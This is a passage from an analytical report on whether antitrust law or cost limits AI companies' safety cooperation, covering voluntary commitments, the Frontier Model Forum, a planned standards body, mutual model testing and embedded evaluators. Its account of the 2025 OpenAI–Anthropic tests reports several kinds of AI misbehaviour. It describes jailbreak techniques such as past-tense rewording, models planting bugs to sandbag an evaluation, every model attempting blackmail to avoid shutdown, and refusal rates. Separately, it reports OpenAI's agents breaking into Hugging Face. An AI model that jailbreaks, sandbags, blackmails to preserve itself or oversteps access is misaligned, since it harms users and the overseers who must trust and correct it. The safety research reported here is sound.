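### How well companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories using a rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. It counted only what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

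This method cannot distinguish a company that does nothing from one that doesn't disclose what it does, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about security. Even so, antitrust cannot explain the low scores, because a company can secure its own weights and publish a general account of how it does so without any agreement with a rival.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) graded the policies that twelve companies had published by then, most of them to meet their Seoul promises. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ran from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. The scores measure written policies against a demanding ideal, so a low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. But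 almost none of the companies specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, a gap in a central part of what they had agreed at Seoul.

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, found in an early review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be right, because a company can promise to stop when its safeguards are insufficient without specifying the capability level at which they would be. The company then decides for itself when it has reached that point.

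The Seoul commitments also provided no remedy when outsiders thought a company had broken them, and nobody had the power to impose a penalty. Time reported in August 2025 that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking them by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and publishing detailed safety information only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

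Some of this has since changed. SB 53, a California law enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Commission's power to fine took effect in August 2026. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access to its models and processes, and Amodei says the Accord advocates similar steps for the whole industry. But researchers may find the Accord itself harder to score if companies do not publish their auditors' findings.

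### What a government's presence changes

Official encouragement lowers antitrust risk but does not remove it, and how much it helps depends on who else might sue. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a voluntary deal with California on car emissions limits stricter than the first Trump administration wanted. California's involvement did not stop the federal Justice Department from opening an antitrust investigation into the four companies, which it closed without action in February 2020.

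Private plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and a signed text supplies one, but they would struggle to show that the Accord caused any harm. A subscriber would have to argue that audits and board committees had made a chatbot worse or more expensive.

The regular meetings are a more promising target for a plaintiff, who could argue that the executives used them to reach a private understanding about when to release their next models. An opportunity to conspire is generally not enough to prove a conspiracy, but a careful lawyer would want an agenda and minutes, and perhaps an official present. Four of the six signatories were already defendants in the subscribers' lawsuit when they agreed to these meetings. They evidently thought the risk was tolerable, at least for talks about standards.

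In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from lobbying together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The six companies could therefore have used their meeting with Trump to ask for a mandatory slowdown, but the ruling would not have protected an agreement made there to slow down voluntarily.

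A president can use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute for mobilising industry, to protect companies that coordinate. It gives them a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement under its procedures. Those procedures require the attorney general to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. The federal government used them during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Neither White House text on AI invokes the statute.

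So a government's presence helps most with promises that were already fairly safe under antitrust law, and would help much less with an agreement to hold back new models. This weakens the test, because even if antitrust were the main obstacle, government-brokered commitments would probably go only somewhat further than private ones.

### Official and private cooperation compared

Official and private cooperation have largely covered the same topics. Soon after the White House announcement in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists its aims as safety research, best practices and sharing information, all of which the White House commitments already included. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025 by letting each other test their models, which none of the four texts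 requires.

The Seoul commitments are the best evidence on the other side, because companies accepted a condition on development that no known private agreement among them contains. But according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), METR had introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before the summit. The leaders had adopted the practice on their own, and the two governments spread it to more companies, leaving each to set its own limits. No company at Seoul promised to stop because a competitor had stopped, the kind of promise that could be challenged under antitrust law.

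Taken at face value, the comparison counts slightly against the antitrust explanation, because companies had official cover to agree on a limit and did not do so.

### Governments did not ask for limits

One explanation is that no government asked the companies to slow down. The administration behind the Accord opposed a slowdown. Basu sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Three days later, The Star reported that the president had also rejected coordination with China (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). This White House was unlikely to include a limit on the pace of AI development, whatever the companies' lawyers thought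 about antitrust.

This reply is strong, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose companies asked to accept a joint limit would agree with probability 0.5 if antitrust is the main obstacle, because government involvement reduces that obstacle, and with probability 0.1 if cost is the main obstacle. If officials certainly asked, the probability of no limit is 0.5 under the antitrust explanation and 0.9 under the cost explanation, which moves even odds to 1.8 to 1 in favor of cost. If there is only a one in ten chance that they asked, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, and the odds barely move.

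Companies can, however, request meetings. In 2023 they asked the White House for a meeting on cybersecurity and got one, so they had some say over the agenda. There is no public sign that any of them asked for a joint limit then. By September 2026, Amodei had publicly called for one, but he still signed a text without it. In November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits and pacing. For Anthropic in 2026, at least, the government's refusal explains the missing limit better than the company's reluctance does. The earlier texts are better evidence of what companies wanted, though they mostly suggest that neither companies nor governments were pressing for a slowdown.

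Texts that required more than the Accord did are more informative, because only some companies signed them. On 9 November 2026, governments including France, Canada and the Netherlands joined several companies in a declaration in Paris. Developers promised to build mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. These promises still don't set a joint limit, because they don't require a company to stop at any particular point.

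Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed in Paris. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list, though all three had signed the Accord six weeks earlier. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, so the list may grow. The American government did not sign either, and some companies may have preferred to align with it. But all six companies are subject to the same antitrust law, and a promise to install an off switch in one's own systems carries almost no antitrust risk. The same is true of the EU Code, which Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Antitrust therefore could not explain who signed these texts, though differences in cost, politics or conviction could.

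## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards body

Leading developers also cooperate without a government's invitation, mostly through the industry's Frontier Model Forum. In September 2026, news outlets reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set common safety standards. These private bodies are a more direct test of the antitrust explanation than the government-brokered commitments, because the companies can cite less official encouragement if they are sued.

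### How the Forum works

Amazon and Meta have since joined the Forum's four founders, but SpaceXAI is not a member. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for joining: the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company could qualify while most of a year behind the leaders.

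Each member of the Forum has one board seat, and most board members work in policy or public affairs. Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the organisation. The Forum has the tax status of a trade association but says it does not lobby. Member fees fund the Forum, and its revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 fiscal year to $3 million in 2025. The 2025 revenue is about $500,000 per member, and less than 2 percent of the pay package that Meta reportedly gave one specialist from Apple. The Forum does not appear to publish a staff count, but its budget is too small to support a large staff.

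The annual report describes four workstreams, on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks companies use to manage severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum has since added one on nuclear risks. The biology group met every two months with experts from inside and outside the companies, and the meetings informed three short papers. One sorts the results of biological safety tests into those developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. Longer technical reports explain how to test for dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors.

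The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments. Paying outsiders to build such a test carries little antitrust risk, especially since regulators and academics can use it too.

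### What members have to do

Most of the Forum's output is advice. Its 2025 paper on biosafety thresholds, for example, describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological capabilities may call for more testing or stronger safeguards. Nothing public suggests that members promised each other that they would hold back a model that crosses such a threshold. If they had, the paper would be evidence of an output restriction.

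The Forum says it played a key role in pioneering the companies' risk frameworks. It may have helped, but its influence is hard to separate from that of METR and the Seoul commitments.

Members pay fees, had to show a safety record to join, and accept limits on how they use information from other members. None of these obligations delays a release or limits a training run. Members may also have voluntarily changed their practices because of what they learned from each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" in the first year of sharing, but it does not identify a product or safeguard that changed. The claim of improvements is plausible, since a company that learns of a new attack has reason to fix the weakness, but outsiders cannot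 check how much difference the sharing made.

### The information-sharing agreement

All the members signed the agreement in March 2025, twenty months after the Forum's launch. It is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities*, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from
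- *Threats*, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who might be behind them and what methods they use
- *Capabilities of concern*, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or let a model operate autonomously

The Forum tested the procedure on material that members had just published or were about to publish. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members later exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. Members have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

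Suppose a safety researcher at one company finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The company can send the prompt through the Forum's confidential channel to the teams that build safeguards at other companies. Those teams can try it on their own models and block it if it works. They may use it for nine listed safety and security purposes, including improving tests, detecting attacks and generating training data to close a known safety gap, but not to make their products more attractive to customers.

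These limits serve as antitrust safeguards because they keep the exchange away from prices, customers and release plans. They would also help the companies show a court that they shared only what the safety work needed. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance. But it does not appear to have published an antitrust policy, and a commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public either. It is therefore unclear whether a lawyer reviews each exchange, whether the Forum keeps records that a court could inspect, or what happens to a member that misuses information.

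Capabilities of concern are the most sensitive of the three categories. If a company tells its rivals that an unreleased model can do something no earlier model could, they learn that the company has made an advance and perhaps that a launch is near. They would still know this even if a rule allowed them to use the information only for safety. The risk is smaller if the warning goes only to safety staff, concerns a released model, or leaves out the model's name and schedule.

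### Did antitrust law hold back the sharing?

From its launch in July 2023, the Forum had a mandate to set up information-sharing, but it spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. This is some evidence that legal caution slowed even fairly safe cooperation. It is unclear how much of the delay antitrust law caused, because the Forum and its members also had to protect trade secrets and decide which information was worth exchanging.

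Legal uncertainty remained after sharing began. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a congressional subcommittee in June that companies need clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export control law, particularly on distillation. Felstead's concern that antitrust risk may deter companies from sharing safety information therefore has some support from the industry. But by then all six members had been sharing information for more than a year, so the uncertainty affected how they cooperated more than whether they did.

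A company also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Because the agreement is voluntary, a member that finds an embarrassing weakness can say nothing. The Forum suggests voluntary channels for near misses and other minor incidents below the threshold for mandatory reporting, and it does not want regulators to let participation in these channels trigger a duty to report. That might make companies more candid with each other, but it would also leave the public and regulators knowing less than the companies do.

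### The plan for a Standards Authority

The Forum can write advice, but it does not certify anyone or inspect its members. In April 2026 a contributor to Lawfare proposed a stronger body, a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google adopted the same structure in a policy framework that June.

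Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He told Axios that the leaders of the other major developers agreed in broad terms and that he wanted the body running by the end of the year. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) adds that the body would create benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that it could also coordinate a slowdown if testing revealed major risks.

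The developers initially wanted the government involved. Within three days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the original reporting, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House reportedly then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

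The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Five days later the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to develop standards through the planned body. As of early December, there was no public sign of a launch.

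### What the Authority would do

According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. It would also decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. This could fill a gap in the Accord, which apparently lets each company choose its own auditor. An auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income may hesitate to fail that developer, so common qualifications would help only if they included rules on independence.

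The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up. Stan notes that reports on the plan do not describe any enforcement powers. Without them, a developer whose model failed a test could release it anyway, and the Authority would be more like the Forum than like FINRA, which can fine brokers and bar them from the industry.

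The choice of leaders may show how independent the founders want the Authority to be. Candidates for its senior posts reportedly include Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is a possible scientific adviser. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. But 李 says the group had not contacted every candidate.

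### Why FINRA is an imperfect model

Government supervision gives FINRA much of its authority and also affects how antitrust law applies to self-regulation. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wire connections to two Texas securities firms, without giving the firms an explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable under the Sherman Act, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. An AI body without a supervising agency would face a similar antitrust risk whenever it refused to certify a rival's model or auditor.

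The White House's request doesn't replace that supervision, because under *Socony-Vacuum* official encouragement confers no immunity. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can give a standards body some protection, but only if its procedures are open and balanced and include due process and a right of appeal. That protection does not extend to the companies that take part. Three founders writing rules in private would struggle to meet those conditions, so the Authority's legal exposure depends heavily on who gets a vote.

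### Could common standards shut out smaller rivals?

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails and that "the dispute is over who writes them". According to 李, others worry that the Authority would become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers, who might have little say in the standards.

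Standards could exclude rivals without an explicit ban. Suppose an audit costs $5 million per model. Auditing one model would take 0.025 percent of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but 5 percent for a rival that earns $100 million. Large customers, insurers or government buyers might also refuse to use a model that lacks the Authority's approval. A requirement to monitor how people use models would be very hard to meet for a company that lets anyone download its model and run it privately.

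In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic tubing out of its model electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel producer antitrust immunity. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit consumers, but only if the procedures prevent companies from using them to suppress competing products. If the founders of the AI body wrote standards that only they could afford to meet, they would profit from those standards but take on antitrust risk.

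The founders' main answer is that the standards would apply only to the most capable models. The Authority would set benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation, and the planners do not expect the first round to include Meta or most open-source developers. The founders would therefore initially bear costs that many competitors would not, which would be unusual for a cartel. Altman has also presented common standards as compatible with competition. 李 reported on 14 September that Altman had renewed his call for such standards and had named a monopoly over AI and losing control of it as the two worst outcomes.

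However, a capability threshold protects small developers only until they catch up, which is when they begin to threaten the founders' business. Testing a model at that point makes sense because it has become more dangerous, but the founders would also gain from making the last step of catching up expensive. Hassabis argues that the industry will have to provide most of the money because testing needs highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. He is probably right, but the companies that pay need not control the votes. Letting outsiders help write the standards, charging fees according to revenue and giving rejected companies an independent appeal would answer much of Gomez's objection and make the Authority easier to defend in court.

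### Legal exposure and commercial cost

| Activity | Legal exposure | Commercial cost to the main participants |
|---|---|---|
| Forum publications and research grants | Low | Low |
| Forum sharing of vulnerabilities and threats | Low | Low |
| Forum sharing of capabilities of concern | Low to medium, depending on what it reveals about unreleased models | Low to medium |
| Authority's rules for incident reports | Low | Low to medium, because reports may expose a product's weaknesses |
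| Authority's accreditation of auditors | Medium | Low, or negative if it keeps rivals out |
| Authority's testing before release | Medium, because a body that rivals control may learn their release plans | Low if it fits the normal schedule, medium if it delays launches |
| A slowdown that a standards body coordinates, as Hassabis proposed | High | High |

The Forum provides little evidence for choosing between the antitrust and cost explanations, because most of its work is both legally safe and inexpensive. The Authority provides more. When the government plan stalled, the companies lost the supervision that would have reduced the antitrust risk of accreditation and testing, but they kept planning. A company that let antitrust lawyers veto every legally uncertain arrangement would probably have waited for a statute or a formal statement from the Justice Department.

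This is only modest evidence against the antitrust explanation, because the White House had asked the companies to agree among themselves, the legal risk was moderate, and planning a body is less risky than running one. The reported functions also leave out the coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's proposal. That function has the highest legal risk and the highest cost, so either could explain its absence.

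## Companies testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous and dishonest behaviour. Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to tell each other, but a company that tests a rival's model can find problems that the rival missed or would have kept quiet about. Companies in a joint slowdown would also need a way to check on each other, so it matters how much access they have been willing to give.

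### The 2025 exercise

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports that it used the Claude models through a public API, which lets software companies build a model into their own products. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because they would have interfered with the tests.

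OpenAI tested whether the models would protect a secret by putting a password in their instructions and trying many ways of tricking them into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, the researchers asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. They were most vulnerable to questions reworded in the past tense, such as how people had promoted racism instead of how to promote it. But when OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader.

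The models differed more in how they handled questions they might get wrong. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, run without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. o3 and o4-mini answered far more often, so they gave more correct answers and more false ones. On short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

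OpenAI also looked for scheming, its term for behaviour such as lying or deliberately underperforming. It had built 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and it ran each one 100 times. In one scenario, a model has to tidy up the code for an evaluation and learns that it would lose its research funding if the result were honest. The researchers then check whether it plants bugs to lower the score. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

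Anthropic concentrated on how models behave in long and unusual conversations. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, it used Claude-based agents to simulate thousands of interactions and to run 50 longer investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the other models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if the researchers gave it a clear opportunity and strong incentive. o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures, but it refused inappropriately in about 4 percent of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4.

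Both companies published some results that favoured their rival, which makes the findings more believable, but the findings are still poor evidence of whose models are safer. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, so those scenarios may have been harder for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models, and Claude models did much of the scoring. Both companies also designed their scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

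### What the companies did not exchange

All six models were already on sale, so neither company's tests could delay the other's release. Neither reported giving the other any model weights, unreleased models or launch plans. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the testing but before the results came out, and Anthropic did not test it. OpenAI could therefore say that several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found were already reduced in GPT-5.

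OpenAI had given government testers earlier access than it gave Anthropic. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and shared their findings with the company before the model's release in December 2024.

Testing only released models kept the antitrust risk low. Other customers could use the same models, though with the usual safeguards, and the companies published what they found, so neither gained much private knowledge of the other's business. Exchanging unreleased models would have been riskier.

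OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated the exercise in 2026, although both had praised it. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as arguing that no single research team can think of every useful test. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and hoped they would show how to evaluate safety across the industry. Anthropic also wanted to publish its test materials so that others could use them without a partnership between developers. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists one such tool, Petri, which is open source and uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. With a tool like this, a company can test a rival's released model without any agreement beyond the rival's ordinary terms of service.

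### Terms of service and the loss of access

Those terms of service can themselves be an obstacle. Shortly after the 2025 tests ended, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes technology news, reports that Anthropic accused the team of breaking its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the dispute was unrelated to the safety tests. He was calling for more such tests at the time, though he expected competition to stay fierce (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*).

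Even if the two events were unrelated, safety testing is hard to separate from commercial research. When OpenAI measured how often the Claude models refused factual questions, it learned about a weakness in a competing product, and it wrote in its report that the refusals limited the models' usefulness. A team that tests whether a rival's model will secretly sabotage code also learns how well the model writes code. A developer that wants to allow safety tests but forbid competitive research has to trust its rival to keep the two separate.

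Anthropic gave a commercial reason for cutting off OpenAI, and antitrust law is unlikely to have been behind the decision. Because Anthropic acted alone, it faced little risk under Section 1. The risk would have been much greater if it had agreed with other developers to cut OpenAI off.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Tests of finished models also miss much of what could go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while its developer is still using it only internally, and the danger depends partly on how well the developer monitors it. An outsider cannot judge that monitoring through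 an API. A rival would need access to the developer's training and internal systems, which would expose many of the developer's trade secrets.

Embedded evaluators can have this access without being competitors. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which he called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. He committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies.

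Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can require redactions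 in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of the first reports from this arrangement, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might have preferred to keep that disagreement private.

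A second METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so readers cannot check most of the reasoning.

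### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic, as these terms show:

| Evaluator and host | Scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
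| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months investigating whether models subvert human control | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
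| METR at OpenAI | METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers analyse the internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and it will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings, including those it cannot make public, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can also explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, a right it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as an essential part of the agreement.

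Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls well short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September statement and presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, which made a weaker promise of outside audits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also finds the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

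Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

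### Antitrust risk when rivals share an evaluator

Each developer signs its own contract with an evaluator, so no developer has to promise a rival anything or show it confidential information. That keeps the antitrust risk low. Some risk remains because METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and competitors can break the law by coordinating through a shared partner, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had organised a boycott of discount warehouse clubs through separate dealings with toy makers. Each toy maker had joined on the understanding that its competitors would too.

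METR would be in a similar position if it passed one developer's launch plans to the other, or if both developers agreed through METR to hold back their models. The announced terms include nothing of this kind. In February 2026, METR published its policy on protecting confidential information, and redactions keep the most commercially useful details out of its public reports. The antitrust risk would be much higher if one auditor's finding required several companies to pause together.

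| Arrangement | Legal exposure | Commercial cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's released models | Low | Low |
| Rivals testing each other's unreleased models (hypothetical) | Medium, because the tester may learn what its rival will launch and when | Medium, for the same reason |
| METR at Anthropic | Low | Low to medium, because the access is deep but Anthropic can redact details that would help rivals |
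| Accenture at Anthropic | Low | Medium, because of the planned investment |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Low | Low |
| One evaluator working for several rivals | Low, or medium if commercial information could pass between them | Low to medium, depending on how well the evaluator protects secrets |

### Why mutual testing is rare

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI could form ten pairs to test each other's models. Only one pair, OpenAI and Anthropic, has publicly done so, apparently just once.

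Antitrust worries do not easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped testing each other's models after one round in 2025. The exercise carried little legal risk, and the two companies publicised it and recommended it to others, which they would be unlikely to have done if their lawyers had considered it dangerous. Lawyers at Google or Meta may have been more cautious. The work involved doesn't explain well why the two companies stopped either, since the tests took some staff time and did not delay any product.

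A more likely reason is that repeating the exercise would have achieved little. Developers can already test each other's released models where the terms of service allow it, and a formal partnership mainly adds the chance to test them with relaxed safeguards. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would also bring more legal risk and reveal more to a competitor. The absence of such tests is therefore consistent with both antitrust concerns and reluctance to share information with competitors.

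The developers' preference for outside evaluators also fits both explanations, since a company worried about either antitrust or trade secrets would rather show an unreleased model to METR than to a rival. But the reasons Anthropic has given are about competition. It redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, and it cut off the OpenAI team for using Claude to improve competing products. Anthropic may also have had antitrust concerns, since the same redactions reduce both risks. Even if Congress exempted all safety testing from antitrust law, Anthropic would still have a strong commercial reason to keep its training methods from OpenAI.

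## Cooperation that carried legal risk but protected revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI guard their methods from each other, but both lose money when outsiders copy their models. Cooperation against copying should pay for itself but carries some antitrust risk, so the companies should be willing to cooperate here if cost is what usually stops them, and reluctant if antitrust law is. AI companies have also taken legal risks in profitable deals with smaller firms, though these deals are less like a joint slowdown.

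### How distillation threatens revenue

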